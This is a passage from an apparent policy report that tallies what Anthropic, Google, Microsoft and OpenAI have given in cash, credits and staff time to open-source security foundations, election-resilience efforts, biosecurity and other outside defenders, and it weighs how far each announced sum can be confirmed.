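| **Outside defence** | **None confirmed** | **$11.3–11.9 million** | **$1 million, plus the clinics** |
| **AI Safety Fund** | **$1 million from OpenAI's non-profit** | | **Over $9 million from all other donors** |
| OpenAI non-profit's safety research grants, 2023–24 | $5.6 million | | |
| Alignment Project | $7.5 million from OpenAI | | Shares of Microsoft and Anthropic |
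| **AI safety research** | **$13.1 million** | | **Two companies' shares** |

All $14.1 million in the cash column comes from OpenAI or its non-profit, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is more generous than Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. Nearly half of the sum is publicly known only because American law requires non-profits to list their grants, and companies have no general duty to do the same.

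The tax returns show that $6.6 million of the cash was paid, including the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund. For outside defence, the minimum that can be confirmed from any one developer is zero. The real figure is almost certainly higher, since Google.org supports the clinics, Caltech received money from the joint fund, and some of OpenAI's 28 projects probably received cash. Apart from the clinics, even generous assumptions add only about $2 million. That estimate includes all of OpenAI's first fund and the full Caltech and Morgan State grants, without subtracting the philanthropists' share.

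## Counting donations to open-source security foundations

Open-source foundations are non-profits that hold money, employ staff and run shared services for free software projects. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave or promised them at least $13 million in cash. By comparison, OpenAI's first cybersecurity fund was worth $1 million, including credits.

### From a company to a maintainer

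The longest route has four steps. A company such as Google gives money to the Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other projects. The Linux Foundation puts it into a security programme, either Alpha-Omega, which mainly makes grants, or the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also runs courses and working groups. The programme makes a grant to a project or the organisation behind it, and the recipient pays a person. In September 2026, for example, the Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust, appointed an engineer, Arlo Siemsen, with help from Alpha-Omega.

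The company decides how much to give and for what broad purpose, and the programme decides who gets it. Alpha-Omega now takes applications once a quarter. Projects apply in the first month, write a work plan with Alpha-Omega's staff in the second, and receive a decision and the money in the third. This is quick for a grant-maker, but a project overwhelmed by bug reports in February can't apply until April and won't be paid until June.

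Once funded, the project chooses whom to hire and publishes a short monthly report on its security work, so outsiders can follow the work fairly well. The agreements set few deadlines, but further funding depends on progress. One company's money can't be traced to a particular engineer, because the programme pools all contributions before passing them on.

Alpha-Omega does publish how it divides its spending. It paid out more than $7 million in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*:

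- more than $3.5 million for security engineers at large open-source foundations
- $1.75 million for package registries, the sites from which programmers download components
- $1.25 million for more than 60 security audits

OpenSSF (2026) gives a lower figure for the same year, $5.8 million for 14 projects. Adding the $1.25 million for audits brings it to $7.05 million, so the lower figure probably leaves out the audits.

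### The joint gift of March 2026

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in funding from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage the money. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, since Google owns Google DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub. The announcement did not give each donor's share, the period the funding covered, or the split between the two programmes.

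AWS published its share of the $12.5 million total, $2.5 million, so the other four groups gave $10 million between them. An equal five-way split would also be $2.5 million each, so each of the four probably gave that amount, but the ledger lists their $10 million as one joint row. AWS has a separate row because it is debatable whether Amazon's own models are advanced enough to make it a frontier developer.

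Alpha-Omega wants the money to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers get the same capabilities. It also wants at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them. The $12.5 million comes to $1,250 for each of the 10,000 projects, while the audits in 2025 cost about $20,000 each. Most projects can therefore expect tools and guidance, and only a few wages.

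Not all of the donors were new. Alpha-Omega started in February 2022, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names Microsoft, Google and AWS as its funders. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million, so its donors must have given at least that much before the new money arrived. The ledger lists this earlier funding as a joint row that began before 2023. Without it, Google and Microsoft would appear to have started giving at the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI.

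The earlier giving also affects how much of the March money was additional, meaning that recipients would not otherwise have had it. If the donors gave equal shares, $5 million came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were new members, and $7.5 million came from companies that had been paying for years and might have renewed anyway. Meta was one of the companies behind OpenSSF's $10 million of new commitments in 2021, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021), but it was not among the March donors.

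### Whether Anthropic's April gift was new money

Three weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic said it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. It announced the donation alongside a much larger offer of usage credits for Project Glasswing.

This donation may well have been Anthropic's share of the March pool. The amount is one-fifth of $12.5 million, the recipients are the same, and Anthropic wrote "we've donated", which suggests it had already paid. But the same announcement said that Anthropic "is committing" $4 million in direct donations, including this one, which sounds like a new promise. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists the gift without mentioning March. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which received both sums, so he was well placed to say if the gift was part of the pool.

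The overlap seems somewhat more likely than not, mainly because the amounts match, but the announcements neither confirm nor rule it out. The ledger therefore counts the April gift as between zero and $2.5 million of new money. Anthropic or the Linux Foundation could settle the question by publishing what Anthropic paid and when.

### Gifts for Python and Apache

Anthropic also gave money directly to two foundations that run their own projects. In January 2026 it promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, or $750,000 a year if spread evenly. Willison (2026) quotes the foundation's plans in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*. The foundation plans to focus on securing the Python language and PyPI, its package registry, but will also spend the money on resident developers, community grants and running PyPI.

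Willison was especially pleased because the foundation had withdrawn an application to the US National Science Foundation in October. It had already given up that public money, so Anthropic's gift probably paid for at least some work that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence for this is stronger than it is for most gifts.

On 7 April, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic for its infrastructure, security and community. This is more than 60% of the $2.4 million annual income that Zorz reports for Apache. FOSS Force, a news site about open source, says most donations to Apache go into a general fund for about 350 projects and their shared services. It asked whether Anthropic was paying back the open-source world or buying goodwill. Anthropic may well be doing both, and its motive doesn't change how useful the money is to Apache.

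These two gifts total $3 million, but only part of that is for outside defence, since a community grant or a faster build system may do little for security. Neither foundation's announcement gives a separate amount for security, so the ledger labels both gifts as general support that includes security.

A day after Anthropic's gift, Apache launched a $10 million Responsible AI Initiative with an initial donation of $1.75 million. Alpha-Omega's list of press releases includes the launch but doesn't name the donor. If the donor was Alpha-Omega, including the donation would count its members' money twice, so the total excludes it until the donor is known.

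### GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub announced another $5.5 million "in Azure credits and funding" for this fund on the same day as the March pool. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* does not say how much of the sum is cash, but it does say that each project in the fund's next session would receive $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in Azure credits, a subscription to GitHub's coding assistant and three weeks of security training.

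That session had 50 projects, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*. At $110,000 each, the total is exactly $5.5 million, probably made up of $5 million in credits and $500,000 in cash. If so, only 9% of the headline amount is money that maintainers can use for living expenses.

Even the $500,000 may not all be Microsoft's. The fund's other backers include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, American Express, Shopify and Stripe, and GitHub doesn't separate their contributions. Unlike OpenAI's usage credits, these credits can go toward ordinary servers and storage as well as AI models, but they are still worth little to a volunteer whose project doesn't need much computing.

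### The total so far

| Gift | Date and period | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | January 2026, two years | $1.5 million | |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | March 2026, period unknown | $10 million | |
| Anthropic to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | April 2026, period unknown | $0–2.5 million of new money | |
| Anthropic to the Apache Software Foundation | April 2026, period unknown | $1.5 million | |
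| **Four frontier developers** | | **$13–15.5 million** | |
| AWS to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | March 2026, period unknown | $2.5 million | |
| GitHub's fund, including other backers | March 2026, one session | About $0.5 million (estimate) | About $5 million (estimate) |
| Google, Microsoft, AWS and possibly others to Alpha-Omega | 2022 to early 2026 | Over $20 million | |

The general support for Python and Apache accounts for $3 million of the four developers' total. Anthropic described $4 million as already donated in April, so that is the confirmed minimum paid by then. The rest may have been paid since, but the announcements show only that the companies promised it.

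The table may also miss recent gifts. Alpha-Omega lists a post called "Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission" without an amount, so the ledger records it as a possible gift of unknown size. Anthropic also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was discussing with third parties how to substantially increase the review and patching of open-source flaws, which could lead to more gifts.

### Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle

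In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Over the next two months, companies and the US government set up several coalitions to coordinate the work. Three of them are easy to mistake for large new donations.

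Akrites began on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation (2026), which runs it, says a shared team will check reported flaws, prepare fixes with maintainers and coordinate when to make the flaws public. If a critical program has no active maintainer, the team will maintain it. This would directly address the shortage of people if the members supply enough engineers.

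The members of Akrites promised staff, expertise and money, but the launch announcement gives no sums, so a frontier developer's share can't be calculated. Ericsson and Vodafone said they would contribute funding. Microsoft and GitHub offered expertise, resources and AI technology, while OpenAI pointed to its own programme for helping maintainers. Alpha-Omega is providing the initial funding, some of which may come from the March pool, so adding a cash figure for Akrites could count the same money twice. The ledger records the developers' contributions as staff time and money of unknown size.

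Athena, which the security company Chainguard launched on 16 June, works more like a members' service. Members send in flaws they have found with AI, and Chainguard removes duplicates and builds repaired versions of the affected programs. Members can get these through a Chainguard product for 30 days before the flaws become public. Some banks had asked the company for help because they had found flaws with AI that they could not fix themselves.

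Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* names banks, consultancies and technology companies among the founding members of the Athena coalition, but no frontier developer. The ledger therefore has no entry for developers under Athena, although the list may be incomplete. Chainguard's chief executive claimed 2,000 patches across 500 projects at launch, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026). He also said the first coordinated disclosures were about a month away. Most of those patches had therefore probably not reached ordinary users, so they are not comparable with the 629 patches that maintainers had released for flaws found by Claude.

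Gold Eagle, the federal programme, is based in the US Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) says it runs on existing federal resources, so the known funding is public. AI companies also contribute resources, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration has not named them. Anthropic has said it will take part. The ledger lists its contribution as an unknown amount and has no row for anyone else.

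### What the money bought

Most accounts of the results come from people who gave or received the money, though many of the results are specific enough to check. AWS credits Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants with the following:

- The Rust Foundation introduced a safer way to publish packages.
- Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fixed two serious flaws.
- The Python Software Foundation improved its detection of malicious packages.
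- FreeBSD, an operating system, moved to a version of OpenSSL that will have support until 2030.

OpenSSF says that security work on critical projects in 2025 led to fixes for 52 flaws. If Alpha-Omega's $1.25 million for audits paid for this work, each fix cost about $24,000. That is much more than a $315 AI scan, but it also pays for people to check the finding and get it repaired. Some audits also leave the project with automated tests it can keep using.

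GitHub reports that its fund has supported 138 projects, which have disclosed 191 flaws and resolved more than 600 leaked passwords and other secrets. These figures don't show how many of these problems the projects would have dealt with without the funding.

Drupal, a free program for running websites, is the clearest example of a grant for the problem that AI created. The Drupal Association (2026) said in May that its Alpha-Omega grant would strengthen its existing security team. In five months, the team dealt with 256 AI-assisted security advisories, which are notices about flaws. The grant therefore paid for work much closer to repair than another scan would have been.

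Critics say short grants pay for tools and temporary posts, but software needs maintenance for as long as people use it. GitHub's offer is open to this criticism because $10,000 and three weeks of training won't keep a maintainer employed for a year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said in the announcement of the March pool that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. He was asking for people as well as money, not criticising the donors, and he praised OpenSSF because he thought it had the staff to help maintainers sort through reports.

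Alpha-Omega responds that its grants are meant to start work that others continue. In its review of 2023, Alpha-Omega (2024) said that foundations had begun to budget and raise money for security staff themselves after receiving its grants. The complaint about tools applies less to Alpha-Omega because it spends about half its money on engineers. The complaint about temporary posts is harder to dismiss, because Alpha-Omega was still paying more than $3.5 million for engineers in 2025, though some of them may have been in new posts rather than old ones that nobody else had taken over.

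A good test of this answer would be to count how many grant-funded jobs still exist after their grants end. Rich foundations may be able to keep paying for them, but Apache's income leaves little room for new salaries. If Drupal continues to issue more than one advisory a day, its security team will need the extra help long after the grant ends.

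## Counting funds for elections, biosecurity and other societal defences

Most of the gifts counted so far help people who maintain software. The confirmed sums for elections and biosecurity are much smaller, apart from one very large pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

### The Societal Resilience Fund

On 7 May 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. The companies were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Microsoft (2024) expected two billion people to vote that year, so the fund came to a tenth of a cent per voter. That was too little to pay for mass education, and the money went to organisations that train people or write guidance.

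| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), part of the American association AARP | AI classes for older people | $450,000 |
| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) | Campaign to explain labels that show where an image came from | $500,000 |
| International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy | Workshops for election officials | Probably €700,000 |
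| Partnership on AI, a non-profit | Updated guidelines for AI-made media | Unknown |

At the average exchange rate for 2024, €700,000 was about $760,000. The three known grants add up to about $1.7 million, which leaves roughly $300,000 for Partnership on AI and any recipients Microsoft did not name.

OATS used its grant to develop ten classes, a printed guide and two videos, according to its *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology*. Two of the classes, "AI and Disinformation" and "Is That AI?", are clearly about deception. Two others teach people to use ChatGPT, and one teaches Google's Gemini app. People who have used a chatbot may be harder to fool with one, but the ChatGPT classes also bring OpenAI possible customers. The ledger counts the whole grant as outside defence, with a note, because OATS doesn't give a separate cost for each class. OATS also tested what students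 knew about AI at the start and end of the project, but its project summary omits the scores, which would be the best available evidence on whether the classes worked.

C2PA develops a technical standard called Content Credentials, which attaches a tamper-evident record to a picture or recording. The record can show who made the file, when, and how it was later edited. It does not show whether the picture is truthful (Ramaswami, 2024, *How C2PA Helps Combat Misleading Information*), and a photograph of a staged event can have valid credentials. Microsoft and OpenAI are members of C2PA, and OpenAI joined its steering committee in the month the fund was launched. They were therefore paying to promote a standard they help to run. The grant still counts because the standard is open and other companies and newsrooms can use it.

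Partnership on AI planned to collect examples of how organisations handle AI-made media and use them to improve its guidelines. In November, Partnership on AI (2024) published new case studies on telling audiences directly when AI has made something. Their subject matches that of the grant, though the fund may not have paid for all of the work.

International IDEA's grant is the easiest to follow because the organisation publishes audited accounts. Its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* list €700,000 in cash from Microsoft and nothing under OpenAI's name. The year and the donor match the fund, so this is probably the fund's grant, and Microsoft may have paid on behalf of both companies. International IDEA counted only €230,000 of it as income in 2024, because it counts grant money as income only once it has largely met the grant's conditions. Its *Audited Financial Statements 2025* show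 another €423,000 counted as income that year and no new money from Microsoft. Exchange-rate changes and similar adjustments over the two years account for the remaining €47,000.

The workshops also began late. The first took place in Kuala Lumpur on 18–20 November 2024, according to International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors*. By then India, the European Union, Britain and the United States had all finished voting. Officials met in Tirana in December, and in Johannesburg, Panama City and Dakar during 2025. More than 40 people attended in Dakar, including election officials from ten West African countries, according to International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Actors*.

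If the five workshops used all the money, each cost about €130,000, although the grant probably also paid for staff and other meetings. Tech Policy Press reports that the wider programme reached election authorities from more than 70 countries. Part of the training covered using AI to run elections, for example to register voters, rather than defending against it. This is useful to officials, but it means that counting the whole grant as defence funding slightly overstates the amount spent on defence.

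### Whether the Munich accord carried any money

Microsoft presented the fund as a way to keep promises the two companies had made earlier, including in an accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty technology companies signed the accord at first. The final list, in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, has 27 names, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

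The signatories made eight promises for the rest of 2024. They would develop ways to label or recognise AI-generated content, assess their models for risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms, and deal with what they found. They would also share what they learned with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

These promises were fairly narrow. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing fake audio, video and images that imitate candidates or officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. It does not cover false news articles written by a chatbot, or models meant mainly for research or business customers.

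The accord sets no funding amount, creates no joint fund and requires no payments. Most of its promises concern the signatories' own models and platforms, so even heavy spending on them would not count as outside defence. The promise on public education could lead to gifts, such as the Societal Resilience Fund, but a company could also keep it by putting advice on its own website. The ledger therefore lists the accord as the reason for a gift and records no money under it.

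### Whether the companies kept their promises

In 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges unenforceable and said they included no way to measure progress. By May of that year, according to CyberScoop, some policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action, and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done.

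The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the most detailed later assessment. It compares the eight promises with what companies told Warner, what they published on the accord's website in September 2024, and what they told the Brennan Center that December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two opportunities to report. Across all three, the average company addressed about two-thirds of the promises. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the six that responded every time.

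These ratings are better evidence of what companies reported than of what they did. The Brennan Center accepted each company's claims without checking them, because the accord gave outsiders no way to do so. Its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) says that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. A company would therefore have failed if it kept its promises without reporting that it had, and could have passed by exaggerating. Anthropic, for example, got a "not met" for public education because its reply to Warner covered only the other seven promises, but it may have done some public education without mentioning it.

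The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common pool for independent audits. Even a small pool would have helped with the existing accord, because nobody now knows whether its 27 companies spent $5 million or $500 million to meet their commitments.

Some of the reports describe help for outsiders. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), Microsoft reported holding more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people involved in politics. The staff time may well have cost a good part of what the fund cost. Microsoft also ran public awareness campaigns that reached over 350 million people outside the United States, of whom fewer than 1% clicked or otherwise responded. The ledger includes the training as an unknown amount of staff time but excludes the campaigns, because Microsoft ran them itself and no outside defender received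 anything.

Google may have given much more than Microsoft and OpenAI together. The Brennan Center credits it with contributing €25 million, but says in one place that the money was for the Global Fact Check Fund and in another that it was for media literacy programmes. Until a grant record shows who received the money and when, the ledger lists Google's support for fact-checkers and media literacy as a gift of unknown size. If the gift predates 2023, it will also need the ledger's mark for older programmes.

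### What happened in the 2024 elections

People used AI to deceive voters in 2024, for example with fake phone calls that imitated candidates. But the Brennan Center found "no direct evidence" that AI-made disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. It still thinks the threat is serious and expects the methods to get harder to detect.

An election year without a disaster doesn't show that the fund worked or that it was unnecessary, because several explanations would look much the same from outside. Few people may have tried to use AI to influence voters, many may have tried and failed to persuade anyone, or labels, moderators and better-informed voters may have stopped them.

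The timing counts strongly against giving the fund much credit. International IDEA held no workshops before the American election in early November, so its workshop later that month can't have protected the vote. The classes for older people and the C2PA campaign could have helped sooner, but no published results show that they did.

The case that the fund was unnecessary has a different weakness, because small effects are very hard to detect. Suppose a state has five million likely voters, and a fake recording persuades one in 500 of them to stay at home. That is 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. A typical opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect a change of 0.2 points. We would therefore expect to find "no direct evidence" of a changed outcome whether AI had no effect or a small one. A very large effect would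 have been easier to notice, so the lack of evidence does count against the more alarming predictions made before 2024.

OATS could have run a better test cheaply by comparing its students with people still on a waiting list, using the same mixture of real and fake recordings for both groups. If the students were no better at telling real from fake, the money should have gone elsewhere. If they were much better, there would be a good argument for a bigger fund. The result would have been useful even if no one had tried to fake a candidate's voice that year.

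### After 2024

The accord's promises expired at the end of 2024, but people went on using AI to interfere in elections. Before Germany voted in February 2025, researchers found a Russian-linked campaign's network of websites with AI-made disinformation, according to Just Security, an online journal. TrueMedia, a signatory that offered free deepfake detection to journalists and governments, closed in January 2025. It published its technology for others to use, but someone else would have to pay to run and update it.

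The Societal Resilience Fund also seems to have been a single round. International IDEA had spent its grant by the end of 2025. OATS did get further support, and OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) describes a multi-year programme that began with a video on using ChatGPT to recognise scams. Protecting older people from fraud counts as outside defence, though it has little to do with elections, and the video is also partly marketing because it teaches people to use ChatGPT. The ledger lists the programme with an unknown amount.

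The ledger has no joint fund for the US midterm elections of November 2026 comparable to the one from 2024. The companies may still have trained election officials or made small grants without publishing a sum. But election offices could not have planned around that kind of help. They hold elections every year or two and need security staff in between, whereas the 2024 fund came from a burst of public attention to one unusual year.

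### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI completed a reorganisation in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received shares then worth around $130 billion, about 26% of the business, and kept the power to appoint the company's board. It committed $25 billion to health and what OpenAI calls AI resilience. OpenAI compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet and protects hospitals, banks and power grids, so much of this work could qualify as outside defence.

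The October announcement did not divide the $25 billion between the two areas or set a deadline for spending it. An equal division would give resilience $12.5 billion, but that is a guess, and medical research can use almost any amount of money. Even 1% would be $250 million, or 125 times the Societal Resilience Fund. In March 2026, the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across health, resilience and other work. A tenth of that, if spent on outside defence, would exceed all the cash counted so far.

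The ledger records the $25 billion as announced, the share for resilience as unknown, and the amount of resilience grants already made as still to be confirmed. The Foundation's 2026 tax return, which will list the larger grants, is not due until 2027. Each grant will then need its own purpose code, because work on resilience could also include tests of OpenAI's models or general AI safety research.

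The relative size of the commitment also depends on OpenAI's share price. At the October 2025 valuation, $25 billion was 19% of the Foundation's stake, but it would be 38% if the company's value fell by half. The Foundation also needs cash to pay, for example, a hospital's security team, so it has to sell shares, borrow, or raise the money another way.

One advantage of this arrangement for defenders is that if AI becomes more powerful and widely used, OpenAI will probably be worth more, so the Foundation will have more to spend as the risks grow. But a serious accident or a scandal over misuse could cut the share price when defenders most need help. A fixed annual cash payment would be smaller but would make it easier to hire people.

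### Whether this is a gift from a developer

There is a good case for counting the Foundation's grants as OpenAI's, since the Foundation controls the company and owns part of it. A grant for a security engineer is just as useful to a town whichever part of OpenAI sends it. Leaving the grants out could also make OpenAI look much less generous than a competitor that gave a few million dollars directly.

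The case against counting the OpenAI Foundation's grants is that they cost the company nothing. The company also did not simply donate the shares, because the non-profit already controlled the business and received them in exchange for its old rights. A charity must use its assets for its mission, so OpenAI's other shareholders could never have kept the money. Google, Microsoft and Meta have no similar parent, so the Foundation's spending is poor evidence of what those companies would give without a law requiring it.

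The grants belong in a total meant to show how much money reaches defenders, since they pay for the same engineers and equipment as any other grants, but not in one meant to show whether companies will voluntarily accept a cost. In either case, money that a recipient spends on OpenAI's models needs a note, because it goes back to a company in which the Foundation owns a large share.

### Biosecurity

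The AI Safety Fund supported one project to detect dangerous proteins, at Caltech. Outside that fund, the ledger lists no confirmed cash gift for biosecurity from a frontier developer, although some of the OpenAI Foundation's grants may change this.

Developers also spend money on biosecurity in ways that the ledger leaves out. They test whether their own models could help somebody make a pathogen, which is work on their own products. In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that works on defences against biological threats, and the investors got shares in return. A group that monitors outbreaks and has nothing to sell can't raise money that way, so such investments don't replace grants for it.

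### The subtotal

| Gift | Cash | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Societal Resilience Fund, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024 | $2 million | Each company's share |
| Microsoft's election training, 2024 | | Staff hours |
| Google's support for fact-checkers and media literacy | | Amount and dates to be confirmed |
| OpenAI's programme with AARP, from September 2025 | | Amount |
| Biosecurity gifts outside the AI Safety Fund | None confirmed | |
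| **Total without the OpenAI Foundation** | **$2 million** | **Four gifts, as above** |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | | Share of the $25 billion, and grants to be confirmed |
| **Total with the OpenAI Foundation** | **At least $2 million** | **Four gifts, plus the Foundation's grants** |

About $1.7 million of the $2 million appears to have reached named recipients, and they had received most or all of it by the end of 2024. Spreading the fund evenly over several years would therefore misdate the payments, even though International IDEA did most of its work in 2025. No cash from frontier developers for elections is confirmed for 2026.

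## Counting free and subsidised access to AI models

The largest pledges consist of the developers' own services. Since April 2026 Anthropic has offered up to $150 million in usage credits, and in September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. The ledger has no confirmed figure for how much of either offer defenders have used.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside the $4 million in cash already counted. The model was not on general release. Participants could scan their own systems as well as open-source programs.

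Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All except the Linux Foundation are large companies that could have paid. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the model through their cloud services, so some of the credits went to Anthropic's business partners.

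More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't name them, so it is unknown how many could have paid. The group includes some open-source foundations, which received credits, and at least one more large company, Cloudflare. An equal split of the $100 million among about 50 participants would have given each $2 million, and the ten large launch partners $20 million in total. Those partners probably used more than that, since Apple and Microsoft have far more code to scan than a small foundation.

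For a company like Apple, the access was worth much more than the credits, because Apple couldn't have bought the model elsewhere in April but could easily have paid for its use. Anthropic could have charged the ten companies and given their credits to organisations with less money. Still, the free trial probably got some security teams started sooner, and the repairs protect iPhone and Windows users at no extra charge. The ledger therefore includes all the credits, with a note that an unknown share went to companies able to pay.

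In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic named neither the organisations nor the countries. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That suggests they are large operators, or suppliers whose software many others use, rather than small-town water utilities. The June announcement mentions no additional credits. If the original $100 million covers all 200 or so participants, the average falls to $500,000 each.

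### Anthropic's other offers

Also in June, Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the full sum would cover 150 governments at that maximum. They get weekly training and Anthropic's publicly available models, but not Mythos. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that California and Texas were among the first to join, and that states and towns were struggling to replace cancelled federal cybersecurity support.

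The Defender Advantage Fund, launched on 21 August, has $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives it three purposes:

- patching live flaws in widely used projects
- automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working

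Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and name the first recipients within weeks. The ledger has no named recipient yet, so it records the full $35 million as announced and none as awarded.

The fund also pays for OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects that Anthropic launched on 8 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Counting the scans as a separate gift would count the same credits twice. Part of the fund therefore goes to finding more flaws, even though Anthropic regards checking and repairing them as the bottleneck. Projects had submitted 116 applications by the time Infobae reported the launch.

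On the same day, Anthropic started a programme for the control systems behind power grids, water supplies and transport. It will send engineers as well as models, beginning with a small group. The other participants include Accenture, Deloitte, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson also reports that Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half of the American states. Some states may not have accepted, and the offers may overlap with the $15 million programme. The ledger lists the infrastructure help as credits and staff time of unknown size.

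Two of Anthropic's August announcements don't count as free or subsidised access because both describe sales. Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic bills them for it as ordinary use. Security companies are also building Mythos 5 into products for their own customers.

### OpenAI's $1 billion

Daybreak is OpenAI's service for defenders it has vetted. Its Blue tier provides OpenAI's main models for common security work, and its Red tier gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May 2026 and split it into tiers in August, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026).

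On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to a new programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. These groups need help far more than Glasswing's launch partners did.

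It's unclear what the $1 billion covers. OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access and in another as access, training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products. "Subsidised" could also mean discounted rather than free. If defenders paid $500 million for services worth $1.5 billion at list price, OpenAI could say it had given $1 billion. For the ledger, OpenAI would need to break the sum down into free credits, discounts and staff time.

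OpenAI aims for defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, by 3 March 2027. At an even rate, they would use about $660 million in 2026 and $340 million in 2027, and would have used more than half of the total by 4 December 2026. The ledger has no report of actual use.

Spending the money that fast may be difficult. If each recipient got $100,000, which is Anthropic's limit for smaller governments, OpenAI would need 10,000 recipients, or 55 new ones a day. When OpenAI announced the pledge, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. If there were no more recipients than that, each would have to use $500,000 on average, which seems a lot for a town with one or two technical staff. To meet its target, OpenAI must bring in many more organisations or rely on a few very heavy users.

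A utility also cannot safely budget for the help before OpenAI approves it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form does not guarantee funding or model access, and it sets no timeline. The programme's other large numbers are no better evidence of help received. For example, OpenAI says that utilities serving more than half of the US population came to a meeting, but Help Net Security observes that this figure measures attendance.

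The most promising part may be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of American public organisations about threats and helps them respond to attacks. Its members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. In the pilot, OpenAI combines Daybreak access with training and hands-on help checking findings and coordinating repairs. That addresses the shortage of trained people, and MS-ISAC already works with the organisations that need the help. But OpenAI hasn't said how many will take part or announced any cash for MS-ISAC itself.

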